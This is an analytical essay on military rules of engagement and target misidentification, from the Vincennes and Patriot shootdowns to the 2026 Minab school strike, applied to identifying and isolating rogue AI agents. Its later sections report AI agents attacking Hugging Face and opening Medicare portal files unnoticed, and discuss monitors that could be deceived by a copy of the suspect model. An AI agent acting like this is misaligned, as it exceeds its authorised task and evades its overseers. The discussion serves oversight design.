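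The indirect effect of the revised rules may have been larger. Every crew in the Gulf knew what had happened to the *Stark*, and the investigators listed the thought of that attack among the factors they had to consider. Sailors who have heard repeatedly that waiting can kill them may be more likely to misread a climb as a descent. But it is hard to separate the effect of the rules from that of the 37 deaths, which would have frightened the crew even if the rules had not changed.

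The frigate USS *Sides* was nearby under the same rules, and its captain, David Carlson, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat. The rules therefore did not compel anyone to fire. The comparison between the ships is imperfect, since Carlson was not in a gun battle.

Time also mattered. On 4 January 1989 two US Navy F-14s met two Libyan fighters over the Mediterranean. The American pilots turned away five times, and each time the Libyans turned towards them. The lead pilot decided to fire only after that, and the Americans shot down both fighters. The Naval Institute article notes that he took more care than the rules required, partly because he had enough distance. A cruiser cannot outmanoeuvre an aircraft, so Rogers could not run the same test, but he could have asked a second sailor to read the altitude from the screen, which would have taken seconds.

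After the loss of the airliner, the Joint Chiefs updated their worldwide peacetime rules on 28 October 1988. The updated rules still emphasised the right of units and individuals to defend themselves, and the Joint Chiefs did not tell ships to wait for the first shot.

### American strikes away from war zones

A ship's captain may have minutes to decide whether to fire, but officials planning a strike on a suspected terrorist in a country where the United States is not at war often have weeks, so urgency explains less of their decisions. American policy on these strikes has loosened or tightened with each change of president since 2013.

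| Year | Who may be a target | Certainty required | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A lawful target who poses a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans | Near certainty that the target is present and that no non-combatant will be hurt | Senior officials in Washington |
| 2017 | Members of a group that is fighting the United States or poses such a threat | Reportedly reasonable certainty that the target is present; near certainty about non-combatants | Agencies and commanders, under plans that Washington has reviewed |
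| 2022 | Named members of an approved group who pose such a threat themselves | Near certainty about membership and about non-combatants | The president, for each name |
| 2025 | A wider range of people, with the details secret | Not public | Commanders, with fewer high-level approvals |

The Obama White House's rules, *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), remained classified until 2016. When the administration released them, a spokesman said they protected civilians more than the law of armed conflict requires and quoted Obama's description of near certainty as the "highest standard we can set", according to PBS.

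The first Trump administration's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) still required near certainty that non-combatants would not be hurt, but it lowered the certainty required that the target was present. That reduction drew the most public attention. Another change may have mattered more, because the threat test now applied to the group instead of the individual. Suppose a group is plotting to bomb an American airliner and also employs a guard at a remote camp who knows nothing about the plot. Under Obama's rules, officials would have had to argue that the guard himself threatened Americans, while under the 2017 rules it was enough that the group did.

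Agencies could also seek approval for a "persistent campaign" instead of a single strike, and could ask for exceptions to the standards if they gave reasons. Just Security points out that when a policy includes exceptions, officials don't have to override it. A spokesperson could then truthfully say a strike followed the guidance without mentioning that it relied on an exception.

The Biden administration tightened the rules in October 2022. The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* required near certainty that the person was a member of an approved group. Obama's guidance had set no standard of certainty for membership. Officials reviewed the list of names every year, and the agency had to send a preliminary report within 48 hours of a strike. The president's permission was required in every country except Iraq and Syria (Kokotakis,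 2023).

Even these rules had exceptions. The president could approve variances in advance for a whole country, and strikes on people whose names nobody knew required a variance. If an agency thought it had to act at once, its head could ask for a faster review, but the president still decided. Faster review is a sensible way to handle urgency because it shortens the procedure without reducing the evidence required.

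In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that widened the range of people commanders could target and removed some high-level approvals, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Hegseth confirmed the report with one word, "Correct." Lamothe of the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon would not elaborate. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed still applies. The boat strikes, which began seven months later, operate under a separate secret order.

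Explaining the change, one official told Air Force Times (2025) that the Biden White House's involvement had made the military slow to strike targets who would soon move. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025), a National Security Council spokesman said that Biden-era bureaucracy had prevented troops from doing their job. A senior defence official told CBS News that the new process could weaken terrorist groups faster but would inherently raise the risk of bad decisions and civilian deaths.

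The earlier system could be slow. CBS describes a leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, when seven decision-makers had to approve each operation and one objection could stop it. Two independent forms of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved group. If each of the seven independently objected to one proposal in ten, fewer than half of all proposals would be approved, and some of the blocked ones would have been sound.

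### The self-defence exception

The 2017 and 2022 policies did not cover self-defence, including the defence of foreign partners. Africa Command, which runs American operations in most of Africa, divides its air strikes into deliberate and defensive ones. Under Biden, senior officials in Washington vetted deliberate strikes. A regional command can authorise a defensive strike without asking the White House if American or designated partner forces are in imminent danger.

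The self-defense exception is necessary because troops under fire cannot wait for approval from Washington. It also gives commanders a reason to describe a strike as defensive, since defensive strikes don't need that approval. If partner troops advance on a militant camp and the militants prepare to shoot, a strike on the camp protects the troops, but it may also have been the purpose of the advance. An honest officer could describe that strike as either defensive or offensive.

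To check whether a deliberate strike was relabelled as defensive, an investigator could ask whether the threatened troops could have withdrawn safely and whether planners had chosen the target before any danger arose. It would also be suspicious if the share of defensive strikes rose just after a government tightened the rules for deliberate ones.

### The Iran war and the loss of reviewers

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. WBUR's *Is the U.S. fighting a war without rules?* (2026) reported Hegseth's boast that American forces were fighting without "stupid" rules of engagement. The forces still had rules, but the change from peacetime to wartime rules greatly widened the category of targets.

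On 4 March Hegseth announced that an American submarine had sunk the Iranian frigate *Dena* in international waters near Sri Lanka. The ship was returning from an exercise in India and, by most accounts, was unarmed. At least 87 people died. Mark Nevitt, a former Navy lawyer, told WBUR that the attack was lawful, because a warship is a military target by nature once an armed conflict has begun, and the attacker need not warn it. He thought the order had probably come from the top. The case was disturbing, but it did not involve weak identification or a junior officer with too much authority.

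Most targets in Iran were harder to judge than a warship. Bowman (2026), in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, describes how the military's civilian-harm specialists review a proposed target. They watch who enters and leaves a building to tell whether it is, for example, a headquarters or a school. They also estimate how many civilians are nearby and consider whether a smaller bomb would be enough.

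By the time of the war, the Pentagon had cut these specialists from just under 200 to about two dozen, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Bowman puts the original number at more than 150. Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, had asked to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine, but it had only one left.

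Cuts like these can let more mistakes through without changing the standard. Suppose planners propose 1,000 targets, of which 50 are mistakes. If one reviewer catches 60 per cent of the mistakes, 20 remain. If a second reviewer working from separate information catches 60 per cent of those, eight remain. Without reviewers, all 50 go forward, even though every order still requires reasonable certainty.

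The Pentagon's leaders defended the cuts. Hegseth has long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats restrict soldiers too much, and the Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant in February 2025. The same month, Hegseth removed the senior lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He told reporters that he wanted the best possible lawyers and no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief". After the strike on a school in Minab, he told Congress that the United States does not target civilians and would investigate.

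Top commanders disagreed with the cuts. In early 2025, Hegseth polled the heads of the military's major commands on three options, ranging from losing 65 per cent of the staff to ending the programme. Nine chose the smallest cut and two asked for no cut. Central Command warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification". These officers are credible because they were responsible for winning the battles that the programme had supposedly hindered. But they were making a prediction, and nobody has published a comparison of errors before and after the cuts.

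The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, evaluated the programme in May. By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives in its plan and partly completed the other four. Work then stalled, and the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm reports due to open that October. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might not comply with a civilian-casualty policy that federal law requires.

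The evaluation also gives reason to doubt that Hegseth dismantled a working system. More than a dozen parts of the Pentagon had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each task until December 2024. Most commands had not recently carried out strikes and still lacked the common standards they needed for positive identification. The inspector general recommended that the Joint Staff provide a sample policy.

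The Joint Staff only partly agreed. Its vice director replied that the department was still meeting its legal obligations and asked the inspector general to delete several conclusions, but offered no new evidence. The Pentagon's policy chief said reviews were under way and rejected the call for a plan to ensure compliance. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* treats the findings as proof of violations, although the inspector general wrote only that the department "may not comply". Wes Bryant, who used to lead the assessment of civilian harm at the programme's centre, told The Intercept (2026) that the Pentagon kept a remnant of the programme mainly so that it could claim to follow the law.

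The casualty figures don't settle the argument. An American air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025, as the specialists were leaving, killed 153 civilians, most of them in two strikes. Two such strikes could also happen under a well-staffed programme. In Iran, Bowman's sources counted scores of incidents that deserved at least an initial review, many of them probably caused by Israel. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, told Congress in May that there were a few dozen allegations. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch wrote in the Los Angeles Times that there are too many reports for them to be isolated mistakes. One report concerns a sports hall and school in Lamerd, where Central Command denies carrying out any strike.

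Hegseth may still reverse part of the decision. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restoring about 70 full-time posts. The commanders supported the proposal, but Hegseth had not signed it by the end of August.

### Targeting doctrine and AI

The Pentagon's April 2026 revision of its joint targeting doctrine adds guidance on civilian harm, but few of the specialists who would apply it remain. According to Bloomberg, the revision also envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them under the current practice it describes. According to the revision, AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing, and the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems.

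A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing the present, while the passage on autonomy concerns the future. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision took several years and drew on exercises and war games. The drafters warn against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and they hold commanders responsible for obeying the law whatever tools they use.

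AI could add a check on targeting or remove one. Several targeting experts have suggested using software to compare target files with public maps, which might reveal that somebody has built a school beside a barracks. If a command uses the time this saves to look at each target more carefully, its standard becomes stricter in practice. If it uses the time to strike three times as many targets with the same staff, each target gets a third of the human attention it had before.

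### Tightening the rules in Afghanistan

Commanders have sometimes tightened rules in the middle of a war. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of foreign forces in Afghanistan, issued a directive limiting air strikes on homes. Troops who took fire from a compound should consider moving away if they could do so safely, but they could still call for an air strike in self-defence if they had no other option. American bombing in Farah province had killed dozens of civilians two months earlier, and McChrystal feared that such deaths were losing the war.

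The United Nations mission in Afghanistan recorded 552 civilians killed by air strikes in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010. The fall began before the directive, since the 2009 figure includes the first half of the year. Deaths kept falling while the number of foreign troops grew quickly, which makes the result more impressive.

Many soldiers blamed the directive for their losses. American deaths rose from about 310 in 2009 to about 500 in 2010. But the American force had grown from fewer than 40,000 at the start of 2009 to about 100,000 by late 2010, and many of the new troops went to the most dangerous provinces. The rise in deaths is therefore weak evidence of the rules' effect. Larry Lewis, an analyst who worked on the military's own studies of these incidents, has argued that protecting civilians did not lead to more deaths among soldiers.

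Civilian deaths may also have endangered troops later. Luke Condra and three other researchers estimated in 2010 that when foreign forces killed two civilians, about six extra violent incidents followed in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. If that is right, a soldier who fires at a doubtful target may protect his own patrol but expose later ones to attack. The estimate comes from comparing districts over time, and some other local change could have contributed to both the deaths and the attacks.

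These studies describe averages, and a restriction can still contribute to deaths on a particular patrol. In September 2009 insurgents ambushed American and Afghan troops at Ganjgal, and officers at headquarters did not send the artillery and air support the patrol requested. Five Americans died from the attack. Military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the headquarters more than the directive, which allowed such support. General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in 2010 and kept most of the limits, but barred lower commanders from adding restrictions without his approval. Some of the trouble had come from cautious officers who made the rules tighter than McChrystal had.

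A tight rule can also encourage people to misreport a situation so that looser rules apply. On 4 September 2009, two months after the directive, a German colonel near Kunduz asked American jets to bomb two stolen fuel tankers stuck in a river. To keep the aircraft, his command post declared that troops were in contact with the enemy, although none were. The bombs killed roughly 100 people, many of them civilians collecting fuel. McChrystal's limits could do little to prevent the strike once the command post had reported a false emergency.

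### What could happen around a suspected rogue AI

All six changes could happen in a laboratory, a cloud company or a government that fears a rogue AI. The table's examples are inferences from the military cases, and none describes a known event.

| What changes | Where it seems most likely | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| The required certainty falls | A government after an attack | Officials order shutdowns on a suspicion they would have ignored a month earlier |
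| "Imminent" covers more | A cloud company | Staff treat an agent that lists the machines on a network as if it were breaking into them |
| Target categories widen | A government or a cloud company | A ban on one model spreads to every model from the same developer |
| Approval moves to lower ranks | A laboratory or a cloud company | An on-call engineer, or an automatic circuit breaker, may act without a manager |
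| An attack becomes self-defence | A company that is losing data | Its staff break into another firm's servers and call it protecting their own network |
| Fewer people check | A laboratory | Managers replace the people who review alarms with an AI tool |

The relabelling problem could be serious because a company has much broader authority over its own systems than over anyone else's. A company that blocks an agent at its own network boundary is protecting itself. If its engineers follow the agent onto a hospital's server and delete files there, they may still call it protection, but a mistake now harms people who never agreed to the company's terms.

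Using AI to review alarms creates a problem that armies don't have. A laboratory might use a copy of the suspect model as the reviewer, perhaps because it is the laboratory's best model. The copy could share the suspect's blind spots and any tendency to deceive people. A different model, or a person who reviews a sample of the dismissed alarms, would be a better check.

Pressure may also push a company the other way. A laboratory that fears losing a race with a competitor could demand much stronger evidence before it stops a run. It could read "imminent" narrowly or decide that only a senior executive may halt training. Each change makes it less likely that anyone will stop a rogue system. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the run that later produced the attack on Hugging Face. No published evidence links that advice to commercial pressure, but a company should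 check for growing reluctance to stop runs as well as for overreaction.

### The case for loosening when delay is dangerous

Waiting for a decision that is certain to be right can do more harm than acting at once. Suppose an on-call engineer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an agent is rogue. A rogue agent would do 10 units of harm an hour, and isolating an innocent one would do 4 in total. The engineer's director always judges correctly but takes two hours to reach. Waiting for the director has an expected harm of 0.3 × 20 = 6, while isolating the agent at once has an expected harm of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The engineer should therefore have the authority to isolate it, although seven out of ten such decisions will be wrong.

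If wrongly cutting power to the data centre would do 200 units of harm, cutting it at once would have an expected harm of 140, so that decision should stay with the director.

Hegseth's September 2026 memo on getting counter-drone equipment to troops more quickly contains some useful ideas for organising this. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and if tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials will issue temporary approvals while the longer paperwork continues. The memo does not change the rules for using the equipment against drones. A cloud company could similarly require managers to give a reason when they refuse to isolate an agent, and make emergency permissions to isolate agents expire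 after a few days.

Greater danger also lowers the threshold for isolating an agent. If a wrongful isolation does 1 unit of harm and leaving a rogue agent alone does 4, the threshold is a 20 per cent chance that the agent is rogue. If news of an attack elsewhere convinces the company that a rogue agent would do 8 units of harm, the threshold falls to 11 per cent. The company should then isolate an agent that staff consider 15 per cent likely to be rogue, and this would be a reasonable response to the news.

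An attack raises the stakes, which justifies a lower threshold for isolating agents, but staff should not also raise their suspicion of a particular agent unless it has something in common with the attack, such as the same model or the same stolen password. Suppose staff had put an unconnected agent's chance of being rogue at 5 per cent, which is below even the lower threshold. If they raise that to 15 per cent out of fear, they will isolate an agent that they have no new reason to suspect.

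## Why identifications go wrong

Armies misidentify targets even when nobody has loosened the rules. A computer may put an aircraft in the wrong category, or a crew may attack the wrong building. Analysts may misread what an innocent man is doing, and a building's file may be ten years out of date. American forces have made all these kinds of mistakes since 2003.

### The Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

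The Patriot, an American air-defence system, uses a computer to classify the objects its radar detects, partly by how they move. On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and on the screen it seemed to be heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query for a friend-or-foe code and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the jet, Kevin Main and David Williams.

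A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery had also not loaded one of the sets of codes that allied aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily ask anyone else what the object was. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world, though the crew only needed to worry about Iraq's. Their training had taught them to react fast and trust the system, but had included little about false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

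On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery and damaged it after his warning equipment indicated a hostile radar.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and, in a summary published in 2005, criticised the performance of the friend-or-foe equipment, the weak links between units, and a largely automatic operating method suited to heavy missile attacks. Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles in the whole war, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the identification equipment had failed on 1 per cent of those flights, 410 friendly aircraft would have sent no reply, compared with nine missiles. A missing reply would then nearly always have meant a broken transponder,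 but the crews were treating it as a sign of an enemy.

A call to the people directing allied air traffic might have saved the Tornado. Looking at the screen again would have helped less, because it displayed the computer's mistaken identification.

### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The attack killed 42 patients, relatives and staff. The crew meant to hit a government building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had occupied.

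The gunship had taken off more than an hour early in response to an emergency on the ground. The crew left without a full briefing or the no-strike list, which names places they must not attack. An equipment failure then prevented headquarters from sending them the list. Over the city, the crew thought somebody had fired a missile at them, so they moved to a more distant orbit, where their aiming equipment was less accurate. The coordinates for the target now pointed to an empty field. The crew looked for a large building nearby that matched the description Afghan troops had given, and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its earlier orbit, the same coordinates pointed to the right building, but the crew stayed with the hospital.

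The American commander who authorised the attack could see neither building. A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, which had the no-strike list, but nobody checked the coordinates against it. MSF had sent the military those coordinates four days earlier. About 12 minutes into the attack, MSF staff reached an American officer by telephone, but the firing continued for about 17 more minutes.

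US Central Command published its investigation in April 2016. It blamed human error, made worse by procedural and equipment failures, and found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not consider the attack a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people faced disciplinary measures and none faced criminal charges. MSF asked for an independent inquiry, which never took place.

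The crew had two ways of identifying the building, its coordinates and its description, and for a while these disagreed. The crew trusted the description, although a city has many large walled buildings. A rule that a crew must stop and ask whenever two identifiers conflict would probably have prevented the attack. Stopping would also have done little harm, since the crew had seen nobody firing from the building.

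### The white Corolla in Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid charity, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and commanders expected another attack. They had more than 60 intelligence reports about imminent attacks, which repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul.

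Ahmadi's Corolla stopped at a house that analysts associated with Islamic State, and drones followed it for about eight hours. He drove colleagues around the city and loaded containers into the boot. The analysts thought the containers held explosives, but they held water that Ahmadi was taking home. The missile hit the car as he arrived in his family's courtyard.

General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". New York Times reporters then reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security cameras and interviews with his colleagues. Central Command admitted the mistake a week after they published, 19 days after the strike. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Said blamed confirmation bias (reading new facts to fit an existing belief), errors in carrying out the strike, and poor communication.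 The drone's video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss at the time. He recommended that a separate team challenge the analysts' conclusions before such strikes.

Confirmation bias can build up from small errors. Suppose analysts begin with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a particular white Corolla carries the bomb, then see the driver do ten things that a bomber and an ordinary man are equally likely to do. The chance is still 1 in 1,000. But if the analysts treat each act as twice as likely to come from a bomber, they multiply the odds by 1,024 and conclude that the chance is about even. More surveillance would make this worse, because it would give them more innocent acts to misread.

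Voss (2025), in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, connects cognitive bias of this kind to the legal judgments that depend on intelligence, including whether a target is military. A commander can apply the law correctly to the intelligence he receives and still kill a family, because analysts have already wrongly judged the target to be military.

### The school in Minab, 2026

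On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab while pupils were inside. The school stood next to a compound belonging to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that the building was inside the compound's wall in 2013 but had been walled off by October 2016. The school later had its own entrances, painted walls, a football pitch and a website.

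Strikes across Iran began at 9.45 that morning. *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites the provincial governor as saying the school was hit at 10.45. Sky News and the research group Forensic Architecture later put the time at about 11.22.

The number of deaths at the school is uncertain. An April article in Lawfare, an American website on national security law, gave at least 175. Iranian state media reported 168, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News, which notes that there is no final count. An Iranian justice official gives the same figure in the Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis from March, gives at least 165. By July, Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural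 Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) put the toll at 157 or more, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two strikes that day. If 22 of them died in the other strike, as the Associated Press reports, at least 156 died at the school.

Iran Prism (2026), an anonymous website, gives a much lower figure, claiming that the human rights group Hengaw had confirmed only 58 victims after three weeks of identifying them by name. Even if this is accurate, a list of confirmed names gives only a minimum, and Hengaw's work was at an early stage. A total of around 156 seems most likely because it agrees with the later counts.

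The United States has not published an account of what its planners knew. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had held American forces responsible for a Tomahawk missile strike on the school and traced it to outdated targeting data. Orenstein also attributes the error to stale intelligence. A paper on a Seton Hall University blog, summarising press coverage, adds that investigators did not know why nobody had double-checked the data. In July CNN reported that military computer systems had warned users that the information was old.

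The UN mission gave a different account. It concluded in September that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Both accounts could be true if planners believed that a commander was in a building their files still listed as part of the compound. Either way, a recent satellite image would have shown a school. The wall had been up for more than nine years, and the 2015 methodology allowed imagery to be at most 90 days old.

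| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A strike hit a working school | Established by video, satellite images and witnesses |
| The missile was American | Strongly supported by several investigations, but the Pentagon has not accepted responsibility |
| The attackers aimed at that building | A finding of the UN mission, consistent with the precise damage |
| Old data led planners to the school | Reported by journalists, citing officials who had seen a preliminary inquiry |
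| Planners thought a commander was there | A finding of the UN mission, with no American confirmation |
| An AI tool mislabelled the school | Not established |

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In its view, the United States knew of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The State Department rejected the report, and President Trump has said that nobody attacked the school on purpose. As of mid-November, the Pentagon said its investigation was still unfinished.

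Lawyers mostly agree that planners did too little to check the target. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) argues that proportionality is not the issue, because the premise of the attack was mistaken, but that the attack almost certainly broke the rule on precautions. Orenstein argues that failing to keep intelligence on a fixed site up to date is itself a violation. A war crime is harder to prove. The Lawfare article says individuals could be guilty if they acted recklessly enough, which depends on whether they knew of the risk and went ahead. CNN's report is relevant because a planner who ignored a warning about old data is more likely to meet that test than one who never saw it. The most recent legal analysis, Amann and Dannenbaum's *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026), weighs the available evidence on whether the strike broke the law. A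 second part, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, covers American accountability.

Many commentators have asked whether AI chose the school. Admiral Cooper has confirmed that his forces used AI tools to process large amounts of data, according to Amnesty International's *USA/Iran*. That does not show that a tool made this mistake, and Opinio Juris argues that the question is too narrow because these tools are part of a larger targeting system. Speed may be the bigger problem. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days, or about one every three minutes. If checking a target took an hour, 500 targets a day would take more than 60 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Central Command had one civilian-harm specialist left. Planners presumably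 prepared many of the targets before the war, so they may have had more time than these figures suggest. However, *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a review of six conflicts for the Norwegian Refugee Council, also finds that AI-assisted systems produce targets faster than people can validate them.

### How often misidentification is the cause

Four cases cannot show how common these mistakes are. The Joint Civilian Casualty Study of 2010, which General David Petraeus commissioned, examined many incidents in Afghanistan. Sarah Sewall of Harvard and Larry Lewis led it and had access to classified files. Lewis also worked on the 2013 study that found misidentification was the primary cause.

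Analysts usually classify a civilian death by what the attackers believed. If the attackers thought the victim was a fighter, the death counts as a misidentification. If they were aiming at a real fighter and also killed people nearby, those deaths count as collateral damage. Some cases fit both descriptions. In the Kabul strike, for example, military analysts misidentified Ahmadi and also failed to notice most of the children.

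The share of incidents attributed to misidentification depends heavily on which records are used. In 2021 Azmat Khan of the New York Times examined more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. Of the cases it accepted, the military attributed only 4 per cent to misidentification. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the casualties. Her sites were not a random sample, which may explain part of the gap. But the military's assessors rarely visited the sites or spoke to survivors, and often had little evidence beyond the video that had misled the attackers.

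Every study of this kind starts from incidents that somebody noticed. Lewis has described 21 air strikes in Afghanistan where investigators on the ground confirmed civilian casualties. The first assessments, which relied on pictures from the air, had missed the casualties in 19 of the strikes. In 2017 Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of about 100 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians, while the official rate was one in 157. Zahn (2026) writes in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the Pentagon's latest annual report leaves dozens of victims unaccounted for.

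This bias probably hides misidentification more than other mistakes. When attackers mistake a civilian for a fighter, they report a dead fighter, and nobody at headquarters has a reason to look again. But a crew that sees a bystander run into the blast knows that something went wrong. Suppose there are 50 misidentifications and 50 cases of collateral damage, and the military learns of 20 per cent of the former and 60 per cent of the latter. Its files will contain 10 misidentifications and 30 cases of collateral damage, so misidentification will seem to cause a quarter of the incidents when it causes half.

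The studies also leave out correct identifications, so they can suggest what share of known mistakes came from misidentification, but not how often a soldier who claims positive identification is wrong. Nobody has published that figure, so anyone who wants to copy the military standard has no measured error rate to rely on.

### Which mistakes would recur with AI suspects

These cases concern people and buildings, so applying them to AI is an inference. Trust in automated classification seems the mistake most likely to recur. Large providers run too many agents for people to watch, so software has to decide which ones people should check. A monitoring tool tuned on hacking tests might flag a bank's agent for behaviour that is normal in a bank, much as the Patriot's criteria covered weapons Iraq didn't have.

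Some researchers have proposed giving AI agents digital identifiers, which would work a little like friend-or-foe codes. But a missing identifier will be weak grounds for suspicion as long as many legitimate agents have none, or have one that doesn't work, just as the Tornado's silence was poor evidence that it was hostile. It would be stronger evidence if nearly all legitimate agents had one.

Attacking the wrong target is also easy on a network. Cloud companies often reassign addresses, so the address a rogue agent used at noon may belong to a pharmacy's website an hour later. An engineer should check the address against the time and the account, and stop if they don't match. A customer targeted by mistake needs a phone number that reaches someone with authority to reverse the decision. MSF reached an officer while the gunship was still firing, but he could not get the attack stopped in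 time.

Old records could mislead a provider as they reportedly misled the planners of the Minab strike. A company's inventory might list a server as a test machine when a clinic has used it for bookings since March. A provider has an advantage over strike planners because it can usually check what a machine is running in a few seconds. It could design its shutdown tool to reject any record that nobody has confirmed that day. The rule would have to allow for cases where the rogue system blocks the check.

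Confirmation bias can lead people to see a threat that isn't there or miss a real one. The analysts in Kabul expected a bomber and interpreted errands as preparations. The OpenAI staff who looked into the alert of 27 June 2026 were dealing with agents in a hacking test, so they already had an innocent explanation for aggressive behaviour. A team that argues against the prevailing view, as Said recommended, would need to challenge findings that an agent is harmless as well as findings that it is rogue.

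Wrongful shutdowns should be easier to discover than wrongful strikes. A customer who loses service will complain within hours, and the provider can ask what the agent was doing. Companies could learn from their false alarms much faster than armies have if they record the complaints and review them together.

### The Medicare portal

Rogue systems that nobody stops are much harder to find. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody discovered this until August, one to three months later depending on the exact dates. OpenAI had needed nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and in that case the victim had announced the attack.

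Rules about certainty don't help in a case like this, because they only set how much evidence investigators need once they suspect something, and nobody suspected anything. The agent got through the way a bomber might get through a checkpoint, by driving slowly and stopping when told.

Ordinary visitors to a portal also open files, so an operator looking for warning signs such as stolen passwords or altered logs might have seen nothing strange. The important facts were who was opening the files and whether anyone had allowed it. The portal's records would show that somebody had opened them, but not necessarily that the visitor was an AI agent. The developer was in a better position to know what its agent was doing, but somebody had to compare the agent's activity with its assignment.

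That comparison could be simple. A developer could list the outside sites each agent needs for its task and have software report every connection to any other site. The people who set the task would have to supply the list. Many of the reports would be false alarms, because agents often have good reasons to visit unexpected websites. Still, a visit to a government health portal during an unrelated task should get a person's attention the same day.

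The incident, like the breaches during Anthropic's tests, does not by itself show that the agent was rogue. Investigators could have looked for an innocent explanation in June, when the activity was recent.

### What nobody has measured

A search in autumn 2026 found no measured false-alarm rate for identifying rogue AI in ordinary use. Researchers test monitoring tools in laboratories, where they know which agents they have told to misbehave. A tool's error rate may be very different among thousands of real customers, who do unusual things for reasons researchers did not anticipate. Nobody knows how common rogue agents are either.

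The known incidents have the same weakness as the military's files, because they include only those that developers or victims discovered and then disclosed. The Medicare case could have been an isolated lapse or one of many similar ones that nobody has found. Wrongful shutdowns leave even less of a public record, because a company that suspends a customer by mistake has little reason to announce it.

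A provider could measure its false-alarm rate by testing only harmless agents. In the earlier example, where one workload in 10,000 was hostile, 80 per cent of the tool's alarms would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless workload in 40,000. When a test produces no errors, there is about 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below three divided by the number of trials. The provider would therefore need to run the tool on about 120,000 harmless workloads without a false alarm. The workloads would have to be varied, since 120,000 runs of one customer's booking agent would show little about other customers' agents.

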